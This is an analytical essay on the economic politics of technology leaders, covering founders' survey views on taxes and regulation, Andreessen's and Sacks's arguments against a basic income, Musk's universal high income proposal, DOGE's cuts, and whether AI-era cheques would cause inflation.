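In one experiment, the researchers randomly split each group in two. They asked one half whether it was fair for Uber to raise fares when demand is high, and 93% of founders said it was. They asked the other half about florists who raise prices on holidays, and 96% of founders said that was fair too. Most ordinary Democrats (61%) and Republicans (58%) considered the florists unfair. Founders gain nothing from expensive flowers, so loyalty to their own industry cannot explain their answer about florists. A broader self-interest still could, because anyone who owns a business benefits from the freedom to set prices.

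In another experiment, people rated the statement "Government regulation of business does more harm than good" from 1 to 4, with higher scores for stronger agreement. Some of them saw a version that named a specific industry. These average scores follow from the paper's estimates:

| Industry named | Founders | Democratic public | Democratic donors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, only "business" | 2.61 | 2.58 | 1.67 |
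| Technology | 2.89 | 2.77 | 2.13 |
| Banks and finance | 2.11 | 2.38 | 1.35 |
| Pharmaceuticals | 2.24 | 2.48 | 1.59 |

The paper emphasises that everyone disliked regulation of technology more than regulation in general, and that mentioning technology changed Democratic donors' answers even more than founders'. This is fair evidence against special pleading by the founders. But the founders' overall score was almost the same as that of ordinary Democrats, and they were less hostile than ordinary Democrats to regulating banks and drug companies. A general dislike of regulation should have shown up in these results.

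A further analysis, which the researchers added after a reviewer's comment, suggests the opposite. They asked whether regulation should increase, stay the same or decrease in three technology fields (drones, self-driving cars and internet data) and three other industries (finance, health insurance, and oil and gas). On a scale from 0 to 1, founders' opposition to regulation averaged 0.28 for the other industries, compared with 0.20 among Democrats, and the gap was about the same for technology. But this comparison combined Democratic voters with Democratic donors, who were far more supportive of regulation in the earlier experiment, so the donors may account for much of the gap.

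Founders differed from ordinary Democrats most clearly on firing, unions and prices, which matter to anyone who runs a company. Few founders would ever negotiate with a teachers' union, yet they were about as likely to want weaker public-sector unions (72%) as weaker private-sector ones (76%), which suggests that their opposition to unions rests partly on principle.

The researchers also surveyed Stanford students in March 2018 to find out whether these views come before wealth. Among computer science students, many of whom go on to start companies, 57% chose "tax, don't regulate", almost the same share as among founders, compared with 39% of biology students. The computer science students also agreed with founders about surge pricing, before they had companies or employees. Future self-interest would not easily explain their views, because they also supported taxing the wealthy.

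The computer science students, though, resembled other Democrats in their views on unions. The paper attributes this to the students' having little experience of unions. An equally good explanation is that people turn against unions once they become employers. In that case they acquire the experience and the self-interest at the same time, and the survey cannot separate the two. Broockman told Gelfand (2020), in *The Rise of the 'Liberaltarian'*, that he was sure self-interest explained at least some of the founders' views.

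The founders' support for higher taxes is the best evidence that self-interest does not fully explain their views, because many of them would pay those taxes. But the survey asked about taxes on high earners, and a founder's wealth is mostly in shares. A founder could sincerely support a higher income tax and still oppose taxes on wealth or unsold gains. For example, a founder might have a salary of $200,000 and shares worth $200 million that rise by 10% in a year. A higher tax rate on income above $1 million would cost this founder nothing until they sold some of the shares. A 25% tax on the unsold gain would cost $5 million at once, and a 1% wealth tax would cost about $2 million.

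According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz called the Democrats' proposal to tax unrealised gains (gains on assets the owner has not sold) an eye-opening shock. The foundation argues that such a tax would endanger whole business models, because owners of private companies often cannot easily sell shares to pay it. This is a serious practical objection, but it also means that the founders' answers about income tax are weak evidence of how they would respond to a tax on their main asset.

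### From millionaires to billionaires

The response rate was 16%, and the founders who answered may have differed from those who did not. The researchers found that respondents broadly resembled the full list, except that too few came from companies that had closed. Weighting the responses to correct for such differences did not change the results. But weighting cannot correct for political differences that Crunchbase does not record. A founder who distrusted academics, for example, could easily have ignored the email.

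The paper does not report how many respondents were billionaires, and a random sample of several hundred founders would contain very few. This matters because the technology leaders who fund campaigns and advise presidents are mostly far richer than the typical respondent. The founders also gave up nothing by stating an opinion. In one of the trial surveys, they were more likely than the public to pick education, health care, infrastructure and the environment as their most important issues, and no more likely to pick taxes. This suggests that they cared about public services, but it does not show how much they would pay for them.

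Benjamin Page, Larry Bartels and Jason Seawright got very different answers from rich people in *Democracy and the Policy Preferences of Wealthy Americans* (2013). They interviewed 83 people in the Chicago area in 2011, half of whom had at least $7.5 million. Only 41% were willing to pay more tax to provide health coverage for everyone, compared with 59% of the public. Only 17% wanted the government to redistribute wealth through heavy taxes on the rich, compared with 52% of the public.

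Party affiliation probably explains much of the difference between the two surveys. The Chicago sample had about twice as many Republicans as Democrats, while Democrats outnumbered Republicans by more than four to one among the founders. The questions also differed, and "heavy taxes" are harder to accept than higher taxes. Still, Page and colleagues found signs that people with more than $40 million were more conservative than the rest of their Chicago sample, though the sample was too small to be sure. If the same is true in technology, judging billionaires by the views of millionaire founders would make them seem more liberal than they are.

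### Leaders, employees and the turn to Trump

Nobody appears to have repeated the founders' survey. In *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians* (2023), Malhotra, one of its designers, conjectured that technology elites had moved right on newer issues such as Covid restrictions and racial equity, but he said he had no survey evidence. The survey team theorizes that these elites support redistribution partly because their racial resentment is low. If Malhotra was right about racial equity, that theory is a reason to expect their support for redistribution to have fallen too.

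In a 2021 study, Hilke Brockmann, Wiebke Drews and John Torpey examined the Twitter posts and philanthropic statements of the 100 richest people in the technology industry. They found that this group had a more meritocratic view of the world than American Twitter users in general. People who think success reflects merit may be less willing to redistribute wealth, but the study did not measure that.

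Most other evidence comes from donations and votes, and it differs by group. The writer Richard Hanania seems to have coined the term "tech right" in 2023 for prominent figures including Musk and the investors David Sacks and Marc Andreessen, according to RealClearBooks' *The First Tech Right* (2025). Since about 2000, Silicon Valley had sent 70% to 80% of its donations to Democrats. Many of the richest people in technology had swung to the Republicans by 2024, according to a *Washington Post* analysis of the 100 wealthiest Americans quoted by FlowingData (2025). The *Post* attributed this to the Biden administration's criticism and policing of the industry, the leaders' often libertarian ideals, and their companies' economic interests.

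Their employees mostly did not follow. Staff at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft gave far more to Kamala Harris than to Trump in 2024, ThePrint reported. Workers at Musk's companies X, Tesla and SpaceX also gave overwhelmingly to Democrats, as Jones (2024) found in *Elon Musk’s employees don’t share his politics*. Almost seven in ten voters in Silicon Valley opposed Trump, according to Fortune (2025). In 2022, however, The Information's *Follow the Money* found that staff at four large technology companies were giving a slightly larger share to conservatives than in the previous two midterm elections. Bosses and staff also differ politically outside technology. ProMarket described research on corporate elites in which most chief executives were still conservative while senior managers had become strongly liberal.

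There is little evidence on the politics of founders and others between technology employees and billionaires. Pirate Wires (2024) found that Silicon Valley's most influential venture capitalists had given $11.9 million to Democrats and $2.8 million to Republicans by June 2024, before several prominent investors endorsed Trump that summer. The Los Angeles Times (2024) found that only about 3% of Silicon Valley donors who had given to a Democratic nominee in 2016 or 2020 gave to Trump in the following election cycle. The New York Review of Books concluded in 2024 that Trump's supporters were still a minority among technology elites, although right-wing ideas had reached a wider audience among them. The switch to the Republicans seems to have been concentrated among a small number of very rich people, at least until mid-2024.

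Technology leaders could change parties without changing their minds about redistribution. The typical founder of 2017 agreed with Democrats about taxing the wealthy and with Republicans about regulation, and had to choose between the two at each election. Regulation mattered more to that choice once the Biden administration sued Google and took a harder line on the industry. Someone could have moved to the Republicans for this reason alone and still have wanted universal health care. *Understanding the new Tech Right*, an essay by the economics writer Noah Smith in Noahpinion, gives both lighter regulation and lower taxes as reasons for the shift. If taxes mattered as much as regulation, either some leaders had changed their views on taxes or they had never agreed with the 2017 majority.

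Donation totals for the 2026 midterm elections are even harder to interpret, because Musk gave so much. In *The billionaires who spent, won and lost the most at the midterms*, Cameron (2026) put his spending for Republicans at $445.5 million, about a fifth of what the 20 biggest individual donors spent on federal races. The next four people on Cameron's list made their money in industrial supplies, finance, casinos and financial information. In *Billionaires are flooding the midterms with cash*, Lake (2026) reported that nearly 80 cents of every dollar from billionaires went to Republicans, but this figure covers every industry. Not all technology money went to Republicans. Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, funded groups that backed anti-billionaire candidates in Texas and Kentucky, according to *The midterm billionaire war as America’s oligarchs pick sides* (Mesa, 2026).

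The purpose of a donation can reveal more about a donor's views than the party it benefits. Bloomberg Government reported in *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) that Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $12.5 million to Leading the Future, a political committee that wants business-friendly rules for AI. A founder from the 2017 majority could support that committee without changing any opinion. Some technology billionaires also donated to oppose California's 2026 tax on billionaires. Those donations fit the majority view less well, unless the donors objected to taxing wealth but would have accepted a higher income tax.

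## Andreessen and Sacks on abundance without basic income

The typical founder in the 2017 survey wanted light regulation and generous redistribution. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, also wants light regulation but expects markets to do most of the distributing. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he wrote that a universal basic income would reduce people to "zoo animals to be farmed by the state". David Sacks, an investor who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, similarly wrote on X in June 2025 that the left imagined a future in which people stop working, with "everyone on welfare", and that this fantasy would not come true.

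Andreessen does not reject all social programmes. He wrote in the manifesto that profits do not conflict with "a social welfare system that protects the vulnerable", because markets create the wealth that pays for it. He objects to paying everyone, since he expects nearly everyone to go on earning.

### The argument in steps

Andreessen's case that people will not need a basic income runs roughly as follows:

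1. AI lets firms produce more with less labour, and competition makes them cut their prices.
2. A lower price works like a raise for everyone who buys the product.
3. People spend what they save on other things, and firms hire workers to provide them.
4. Technology makes each worker more productive, so wages rise.
5. Most people therefore keep earning while their money buys more, and they need no new public payment.

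In his remark about zoo animals, he also claims that a basic income would damage the people who receive it. That could be true or false regardless of how many jobs automation destroys.

### How much innovators keep

Andreessen argues that the gains spread widely. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators capture only about 2% of the value they create, and concludes that innovation is philanthropic "by a 50:1 ratio".

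Nordhaus estimated how much of each productivity gain businesses kept as profit above the normal return on capital instead of passing it on in lower prices. In his 2004 paper, he put this share at about 7% initially and judged that it shrank by about 20% a year as rivals caught up. If an invention saves $100 million a year, the innovator keeps $7 million in the first year, $5.6 million in the second and $4.5 million in the third. Over 15 years, the innovator collects about $34 million of the $1.5 billion saved, or just over 2%. Nordhaus extended the analysis to major industries in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005) and again found that innovators kept a tiny fraction of the gains.

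Nordhaus's 2% estimate leaves out ordinary profits. If a company builds a $10 billion data centre and earns a normal return on it, that return doesn't count towards the 2%. Owners' total income could therefore grow substantially as firms replace staff with computers, even if innovators still kept only 2% of the value of their inventions. Nordhaus also did not estimate how the other 98% is split among everyone else.

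AI companies might keep more than Nordhaus's average if rivals could not copy them, but Sacks gave a good reason to think that rivals can. In August 2025 he pointed out that several American companies kept overtaking one another with models of similar quality, and that open-source models offered 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*). This competition should keep AI cheap for users, but it does less to limit the income of people who own scarce things that every AI company needs, such as advanced chips, electricity and suitable land.

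### Why care and rent may not get cheaper

Even if competition passes on nearly all of the savings, some prices may rise. In the 1960s the economists William Baumol and William Bowen noticed that performing a string quartet takes as many hours of musicians' time as it did when it was written. Musicians' pay has risen anyway, because they could otherwise leave for better-paid work.

The same happens with care. Suppose a factory worker and a carer each earn $20 an hour, and the factory worker makes 10 units an hour, so each unit costs $2 in labour. If better machines double the factory worker's output and the factory doubles pay to $40, a unit still costs $2 in labour, but care homes must now pay about $40 an hour or lose their staff. An hour of care then costs as much as 20 units instead of 10. Baumol stressed that the country can still afford all the care it had before, because it produces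 more of everything else. But a household can afford it only if its income has kept up.

Andreessen blames governments for these price rises. In *Followup To Why AI Won't Cause Unemployment*, he wrote that televisions and toys get cheaper because governments mostly neither regulate nor subsidise them, while health care, education and housing get more expensive because governments do both. The evidence on education and health care favours Baumol's explanation. Eric Helland and Alex Tabarrok, two economists sceptical of regulation, examined both explanations in *Why Are the Prices So Damn High?* (2019) and found that rising pay for skilled staff accounted for most of the increase. Lightly regulated services such as car repair have also become more expensive relative to goods. Andreessen's explanation holds up better for housing, because zoning rules restrict how many homes builders can put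 up.

Andreessen first used this point to reassure workers. Fortune (2023) reported his view that AI would not take many jobs because innovation was "virtually forbidden" in much of the economy. The newsletter Understanding AI also doubts that AI will cause mass unemployment, though without blaming regulation. It notes that computers and smartphones brought only modest changes to health care, education and housing. But if AI barely changes clinics and schools, whether because of rules or for other reasons, it can't make them much cheaper, and people get less of the promised abundance.

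### A household budget

Jeff Bezos told CNBC (2026) that an entry-level Amazon worker in Queens, New York, earns about $52,000 a year and pays more than $10,000 of it in tax. That leaves roughly $3,500 a month. The hypothetical budget below divides this money between rent, care and goods that machines can make. The $1,400 rent is low for Queens, so the worker probably shares a flat. Automation then halves the price of the goods but not of rent or care.

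| Monthly budget | Before | Goods at half price, job kept | Goods at half price, job lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take-home pay | $3,500 | $3,500 | $0 |
| Rent | $1,400 | $1,400 | $1,400 |
| Health care and child care | $700 | $700 | $700 |
| Automated goods | $1,400 | $700 | $700 |
| Left over | $0 | $700 | −$2,800 |

If the worker keeps the job, the same purchases cost a fifth less, which is equivalent to a 25% raise. This is what Andreessen means when he calls a lower price a raise. But if rent and care costs later rose by a third, the worker would lose the extra $700.

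If the worker loses the job, lower prices cut the monthly shortfall from $3,500 to $2,800. Even if the goods were free, rent and care would still cost $2,100. New York's unemployment insurance, an existing social programme, would cover most of the $2,800 shortfall by paying this worker about $500 a week, or nearly $2,200 a month before tax, for up to 26 weeks. After that, the worker would have to find a job or draw on savings or other help.

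The example assumes that care costs the same in both cases. If many people lost other jobs and looked for care work instead, Baumol's mechanism would run in reverse, and care would get cheaper because carers' wages would fall.

### Bezos's tax proposal

In the same May 2026 interview, Bezos proposed that the lower-earning half of Americans pay no federal income tax, to help workers who struggle with rent and groceries. He called higher taxes on people like himself a "perfectly valid policy debate", but said they would not help these workers. He thinks the government's problem is spending, not revenue. His example was New York City, which he said spends $44,000 a year per pupil, about 30% more than Chicago, Los Angeles or Boston, without better results.

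Bezos's main example was a nurse in Queens who earns $75,000 and pays more than $12,000 in tax. But the lower half consists of taxpayers who earn less than $53,801 (CBS News, 2026), so the nurse would get nothing. The Amazon worker on $52,000 would just qualify. A single person who earns that much and takes the standard deduction owes about $4,060 in federal income tax for 2026, so the plan would add about $340 a month to the budget above. The worker would still pay nearly $4,000 a year in payroll taxes, plus state and city taxes.

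Most people in the lower half would gain much less. The lower half paid 3.3% of all federal income tax in 2023, according to the National Taxpayers Union. Combined with the Tax Foundation's taxpayer counts, this comes to about $71 billion, or roughly $925 per return. That figure overstates what they pay, because the official data leave out tax credits that the government pays in cash. With those credits included, the bottom 40% already pay effectively no federal income tax on average, the Star-Telegram reported.

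The plan would also create a sharp threshold. If only people below $53,801 were exempt, a single worker who earned one dollar more would owe about $4,300. Congress could avoid this by phasing the exemption out or by exempting the same amount of income for everyone, but either change would cost more than $71 billion.

Bezos is right that doubling one billionaire's taxes would do little for a nurse or a teacher, but taxes on the rich could pay for his own plan. The top 1% paid about $823 billion in federal income tax in 2023, or 38.4% of the total, according to the National Taxpayers Union Foundation (2026). Raising that by 9% would replace the $71 billion that the lower half pays. Bezos would rather cut waste, which may be possible because $71 billion is only about 1% of federal spending.

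Whoever pays for it, the plan offers nothing to people without a job, since they have no wages to tax. Bezos expects few people to be in that position, because he predicts that AI will cause a labour shortage. He thinks cheaper food and housing will let many two-income households drop to one earner.

### Whether people will still have work

Every version of this argument relies on continued demand for labour. Andreessen wrote in a June 2023 essay, quoted by Fortune (2023), that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will". In April 2026 he called stories of job losses from AI "all fake", according to Common Dreams, a left-wing news site, which pointed to 8,000 job cuts at Meta and a 17% cut at the software company Intuit. Layoffs at particular companies do not prove him wrong, because the people laid off may find work elsewhere.

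The best evidence on his side is that past fears of mass unemployment did not come true. George (2026), in *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, restated the case for Andreessen's firm. The share of American workers in farming fell from about a third in the early twentieth century to about 2% in 2017, but most of the others found work in factories, shops, hospitals and offices. Spreadsheets coincided with the loss of about a million bookkeeping jobs and the creation of about 1.5 million jobs for financial analysts. Travel agencies employ half as many people as in 2000, but their workers' average pay has risen from 87% of the private-sector average to 99%. That rise may overstate the technology's benefit, since average pay also goes up if the worst-paid agents leave.

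George found that most recent studies detected almost no effect of AI on total employment. He acknowledged one exception, which is that researchers at Stanford, the Dallas Federal Reserve and the Census Bureau all found that entry-level jobs AI can do were harder to get. He also expects painful transitions, and says his firm supports retraining. His position is more careful than Andreessen's "all fake", and is compatible with temporary help.

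George accuses pessimists of the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work to share out. People's wants do keep growing, as he says, but this creates jobs only if people are needed to satisfy them. Americans travelled and shipped far more goods in 1960 than in 1915, yet the number of horses and mules in the country fell from about 26 million to about 3 million, because engines did the extra work. The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses in this way in the 1980s. Unlike horses, people can learn new trades, and every previous wave of automation left them trades to learn. If a technology can learn the new trades too, the history of farm workers and bookkeepers is a weaker guide.

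Sacks argued in August 2025 that AI was nowhere near this, because models needed detailed instructions and could not set their own goals, and people had to check the results. These observations were about the models of that time, and they support his conclusion less as models complete longer tasks without help.

Andreessen's more general answer is that comparative advantage "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology". Suppose an hour of computing can produce 100 designs or 10 letters, while a person can produce 1 design or 1 letter in an hour. Each letter a computer writes means 10 fewer designs, compared with 1 fewer if a person writes it. Total output is therefore highest if people write the letters, even though computers are better at both tasks.

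This gives people something useful to do but does not guarantee a wage they can live on. If an hour of computing costs $20 and a computer can write a letter for $2, nobody will pay a person more than $2 for the hour they take to write one. If computing is scarce and an hour of it costs $1,000, the person can earn up to $100. The economics writer Noah Smith argued in 2024 that such scarcity could keep human pay high even if AI became better at everything. But in his manifesto Andreessen looks forward to intelligence that is "too cheap to meter", which would push the limit on this person's pay towards zero. The limit would apply to all work except what customers specifically want a human to do.

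He also claims that technology raises wages because pay follows each worker's productivity, and that 300 years of history prove it. Wages have risen enormously over long periods, but the recovery in wages came too late for most handloom weavers, and typical American pay has lagged behind productivity since 1973. As Acemoglu and Johnson argue, machines that only replace people can raise output per worker without raising pay.

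In a January 2025 post that Benzinga reproduced, Andreessen wrote that if AI made wages crash, productivity would soar and people could buy everything they need "for pennies". Landymore's *Top AI Investor Says Goal Is to Crash Human Wages* treated this as an ambition, but Andreessen was describing what would follow if wages fell. His reasoning has some force. AI could drive all wages down only if it did people's work very cheaply, and competition would then make most products cheap too, so a small amount of savings would go a long way. But a person with no savings and no wage could not buy even very cheap products, and land in places like Queens would still be scarce. Public payments would be unusually affordable in this scenario because supporting someone would cost so little.

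According to *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* (Mureithi, 2026), the futurist Martin Ford argues, as the 1964 memorandum to President Johnson did, that something else must give consumers money to spend if jobs no longer do. Dario Amodei of Anthropic accepts that long-term income support would probably be necessary if demand for labour fell permanently, according to *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026). Andreessen's reasons for thinking that people will not need a basic income are strong if the economy still needs most of them to work, but weak otherwise.

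### Whether a basic income would harm people

Andreessen wrote that people are meant "to be useful, to be productive, to be proud", but the manifesto contains no evidence that a basic income would prevent this. Some of the best evidence for the importance of work comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile mill closed around 1930. The sociologists Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel found that people there had far more free time but did less with it. Loans from the workers' library fell by nearly half. Unemployment benefit did not restore the routine and purpose their jobs had provided.

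But the villagers suffered because they lost their jobs. Without their benefit, they would have gone hungry as well. The benefit was also very different from a UBI, because they would have lost it if they had found work. A UBI continues when a person takes a job, so it discourages work less than a means-tested benefit does. It may still lead some people to work less. In the American experiments of the 1970s, husbands with a guaranteed income cut their hours by about 5%, which is a real drawback but far from life in a zoo.

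Bezos also worries about dependence. He gives about $100 million a year to shelters for homeless families, and likes them because they teach parents skills and most families leave within six months. Yet he welcomes the prospect that one earner in many couples will stop working when goods get cheaper. That person would then depend on a partner's wage. If working less is good when lower prices allow it, it can't be harmful in itself when a public payment allows it. The objection to such a payment has to be about who pays for it, or about how depending on the state affects people.

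Sacks is most worried about the power of the state. In June 2026 he opposed Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to give the public a half stake in the big AI companies (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). He said he could "almost support" it as a "stupidity tax" on AI executives who had frightened people with predictions of job losses. But he warned that a government that owned AI could use it to watch citizens and make benefits depend on approved behaviour. Trump, his former boss, was more interested in a partnership that would share the companies' success with the public.

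The danger Sacks describes would be greatest in an economy with little work, where people could neither go on strike nor earn a living without the state's approval. It is a good reason to keep public investors from running AI companies, and to put payments into law so that officials cannot withhold them from critics. The case it makes against having payments at all is weaker, because without them people with no work or wealth would depend on relatives, charities or employers, who can also attach conditions.

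## Elon Musk's federal cuts and his proposal for a universal high income

Elon Musk predicts even more abundance than Marc Andreessen, but he expects people to need government payments once AI does most of the work. He has said something like this for ten years. In 2025 he effectively led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump created to cut federal spending.

### What Musk has said since 2016

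| Date | Occasion | Musk's position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2016 | CNBC interview | Automation will probably lead to a universal basic income |
| February 2017 | Summit in Dubai | Some kind of basic income will be necessary |
| July 2020 | Twitter | Supports a basic income, because cash lets people decide what they need |
| August 2021 | Tesla robot launch | A basic income will be needed in the long run, but not yet, because the robot does not work |
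| November 2023 | Talk with Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister | AI will bring a universal high income instead of a basic one |
| May 2024 | VivaTech conference, Paris | Probably nobody will need a job, and there will be a universal high income |
| February 2025 | Joe Rogan's podcast | Social Security is a Ponzi scheme |
| March 2025 | Fox Business interview | Waste and fraud in entitlements are the big target for cuts |
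| April 2026 | X | Federal cheques are the best answer to unemployment caused by AI |
| July 2026 | Interview with The Economist | The Treasury should send people cheques, and money will not matter by 2036 |
| September 2026 | White House | Everyone will have a high income and better medical care than Musk has now |

Musk first contrasted "high" with "basic" income in late 2023, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Advocates Universal High Income Government Checks* (2026). The philosopher Karl Widerquist, a long-standing advocate of basic income, considers "high income" little more than a new name for it. In *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income* (2026), he argues that "basic" means the payment is a base under whatever else a person earns, so it can be as large as the economy can sustain.

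Musk repeated the proposal in June 2026, calling for direct payments from the Treasury (Mullick, 2026, *Elon Musk proposes direct Treasury payments to Americans in AI-driven economy*). He has not specified an amount, a source of funding, a timetable or eligibility rules (Barrington, 2026, *Elon Musk Wanted Trillions Cut From Washington*).

Musk's remark to Rogan was about ageing. Fewer workers are paying for pensioners who live longer, and Hetzner reported that Musk feared the system would run out of money. The worry is reasonable, since the programme's trustees predicted in 2024 that it would be unable to pay full benefits by 2035. But Jacobson notes that Congress can prevent this by raising taxes or trimming benefits, whereas a Ponzi scheme has to collapse. Although Musk's stated reason was ageing, someone who expects automation to shrink the wages that fund these pensions has good reason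 to want a payment funded another way.

### The Fox Business interview

On 10 March 2025 Musk spoke to Larry Kudlow, a Fox Business host and former Trump adviser. According to Rev's transcript, *Elon Musk Fox Interview*, Kudlow first suggested that DOGE was only auditing Social Security, not changing its policy, and Musk agreed. Musk said people were using fake or stolen Social Security numbers to claim benefits and loans, and he put the fraud at about half a trillion dollars a year.

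Near the end, Kudlow asked whether a final report would come in mid-2026. Musk answered that reports mean nothing without action, then turned to entitlements, programmes such as Social Security and Medicare that must pay everyone who meets the legal conditions. In Rev's transcript, he spoke of "the waste report in entitlement spending", said that entitlements make up most federal spending, and added "that's the big one to eliminate". He put it at $500 billion to $700 billion a year. He then said that Democrats used this money to attract illegal immigrants and turn them into voters.

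Associated Press' *Musk eyes Social Security and benefit programs for cuts* (2025) and CNN's report by Shelton (2025) left out the opening words of Musk's remark, which made him seem to want to eliminate entitlements themselves. In *FACT CHECK* (2025), the White House quoted him as saying "the waste and fraud in entitlement spending" and promised that the administration would not cut benefits. The Hill's *White House says Trump won't cut Social Security, Medicare after Musk remarks* has almost the same wording, so "waste report" in Rev's transcript is probably a mishearing.

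The White House's reading is better, because Musk had used the same figure of half a trillion dollars for fraud a few minutes earlier, and it is far too small to be the cost of all entitlements. Social Security alone costs roughly $1.4 trillion, about a fifth of the federal budget.

But cutting fraud in these programmes is unlikely to save so much. The figure comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, which estimated in 2024 that the whole government lost between $233 billion and $521 billion a year to fraud. The GAO used data from 2018 to 2022, which include the pandemic's emergency schemes, and did not break the total down by programme. Musk assigned the top of this range, or more, to entitlements alone. Improper payments in Social Security, which include honest mistakes, have been around 1% of its spending, or about $14 billion a year. Most of the $500 billion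 would therefore have to come from other programmes or from people who are entitled to their benefits.

Musk's claim about immigrants is even weaker. People without legal status cannot claim Social Security or ordinary Medicaid, and the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy estimated that they paid $25.7 billion in Social Security taxes in 2022. His example, federal emergency money spent on New York hotels, was not entitlement spending.

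The next day Trump's press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said he would protect Social Security, Medicare and Medicaid for Americans "who paid into these entitlement programs and deserve those hard-earned benefits", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump will ‘protect’ entitlements despite Musk’s elimination talk*. Paying in to earn benefits describes social insurance but not Medicaid, which is means-tested. Congress cut Medicaid four months later.

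### What DOGE did at Social Security

In February 2025 the Social Security Administration announced that it would cut its staff from about 57,000 to 50,000 and its regional offices from ten to four. Its acting head had helped DOGE's team before Trump promoted him. After the cuts, each remaining employee had to serve 14% more people, though no one's legal right to a pension changed.

DOGE also listed dozens of Social Security premises among the leases it wanted to end. The Social Security Administration replied that most were little-used hearing rooms and that it was not permanently closing local offices. In March the agency announced that people would no longer be able to prove their identity by telephone, which would have required many old and disabled claimants to visit an office. It dropped most of this plan in April after protests. The news site Nextgov reported that new checks then found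 only two probable frauds among more than 110,000 telephone claims.

Some of the fraud claims came from misread statistics. That March, a DOGE engineer appearing with Musk on Fox News said that 40% of calls to Social Security came from fraudsters. The agency had said that about 40% of fraud involving changes to bank details happened by phone. If a million people called and there were 1,000 frauds, 400 of them by phone, then 40% of the fraud would happen by phone but only 0.04% of the calls would be fraudulent.

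Musk also told Kudlow that the agency's database listed 20 million dead people as alive. He was roughly right about the database. In 2023 the agency's inspector general found 18.9 million people born in 1920 or earlier with no recorded death, but about 98% of them were receiving no payments. By February 2025, Fortune (2025) had already reported that others had disproved DOGE's claim that tens of millions of dead people were collecting benefits. Musk had a stronger point when he said that criminals can use a dead person's number to defraud other programmes.

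### Claimed and measured savings

DOGE originally aimed to save $2 trillion. In the Kudlow interview, Musk said it was saving more than $4 billion a day and would reach $1 trillion unless someone stopped it. By July 2026, the savings total on its website was $215 billion, about 3% of a year's federal spending.

The GAO examined the $110 billion of claimed savings that DOGE attributed to contracts, grants and leases. GAO's *DOGE WALL OF RECEIPTS* (2026) found too little information to check how DOGE had calculated 96% of the savings on grants. DOGE claimed $1.7 billion from a contract for computer services at military clinics, although nobody had ended or reduced the contract. It claimed $113 million from leases, but its own entries added up to $53.5 million. Agencies had taken no steps to end 2,503 contracts for which DOGE claimed $27.4 billion, according to the Senate Homeland Security and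 Governmental Affairs Committee's *Peters & Blumenthal Release GAO Report Finding DOGE Misled Americans*, a statement by two Democratic senators who had requested the audit. The GAO did not estimate the true total, and some of the savings may be real.

Few of these savings came from benefit payments to Americans. The largest claimed savings on grants were at the health department and USAID, which ran health and relief programmes abroad. Musk told The Economist that nobody had died because of the USAID cuts, since private donors such as the Gates Foundation could have stepped in. But USAID managed more than $35 billion in 2024, about four times what the Gates Foundation spends in a year, and patients on HIV drugs cannot wait for donors to reorganise.

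### The 2025 law that cut benefits

Congress made much larger cuts in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which Trump signed on 4 July 2025, after Musk had left government. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of laws, expected the law to reduce federal spending on Medicaid by about $900 billion over ten years and on food stamps by about $187 billion. It also expected 10 million more people to lack health insurance by 2034. Because the law cut taxes by more than it cut spending, it would add $3.4 trillion to deficits.

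On 3 June Musk called the bill a "disgusting abomination" because it would increase the deficit, and he urged members of Congress to vote it down. He publicly objected to its spending but did not campaign against its benefit cuts. His opposition makes the law a separate matter from DOGE's actions, but it is not evidence that he wanted to protect Medicaid.

### Whether the cheques would cause inflation

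In his April 2026 post, Musk wrote that AI and robots would increase output "far in excess of the increase in the money supply", so the payments would not cause inflation. He told The Economist that inflation is simply the ratio of money to goods and services. Economists use a slightly fuller equation:

Money × velocity = prices × output

Velocity is the number of times a dollar is spent in a year. The table starts with an imaginary economy that has $1,000 of money, a velocity of 5 and an output of 1,000 units. Total spending is $5,000, so each unit costs $5.

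| Case | Money | Velocity | Output | Price per unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the payments | $1,000 | 5 | 1,000 | $5.00 |
| Output keeps pace | $1,500 | 5 | 1,500 | $5.00 |
| Payments come first | $1,500 | 5 | 1,050 | $7.14 |
| Output outruns money | $1,200 | 5 | 1,500 | $4.00 |

Musk is right that the government can hand out newly created money without raising prices if output grows as fast as the money supply. If output grows faster, prices fall, which is what he expects. But if the government sends the cheques before robots raise output, prices rise by 43% in this example. Velocity can also change. If people in the second case spent each dollar six times a year instead of five, the price would rise to $6.

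The pandemic is a recent example of payments coming before higher output. The US money supply grew by about 40% between February 2020 and early 2022, partly to finance cheques to households, while output barely grew. People held on to much of the money, but by mid-2022 prices were about 14% higher than before the pandemic. Shortages of goods and energy also contributed to the increase. In September 2026, when Trump promised every adult $5,000, economists quoted in CBS News' *Trump's $5,000 dividend would reignite inflation and swell the U.S. deficit* (2026) again warned of inflation.

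The best defence of Musk's idea is that a very productive economy would need new money anyway. If output grows much faster than the money supply, prices fall, and people may delay purchases while borrowers struggle to repay debts fixed in dollars. The government could prevent this by creating money and giving it to everyone. The Henry George School of Social Science's *WHAT WOULD HENRY GEORGE SAY?* grants that the argument has some merit in theory, but notes that it assumes robots could quickly produce whatever people wanted to buy with the extra money.

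The equation also shows how much the government could pay in this way. The US money supply is about $23 trillion. If velocity is constant, the supply can grow as fast as output without raising prices. Dividing the new money among 270 million adults gives these amounts for the first year:

| Yearly growth in output | New money | Payment per adult |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | $0.46 trillion | $1,700 |
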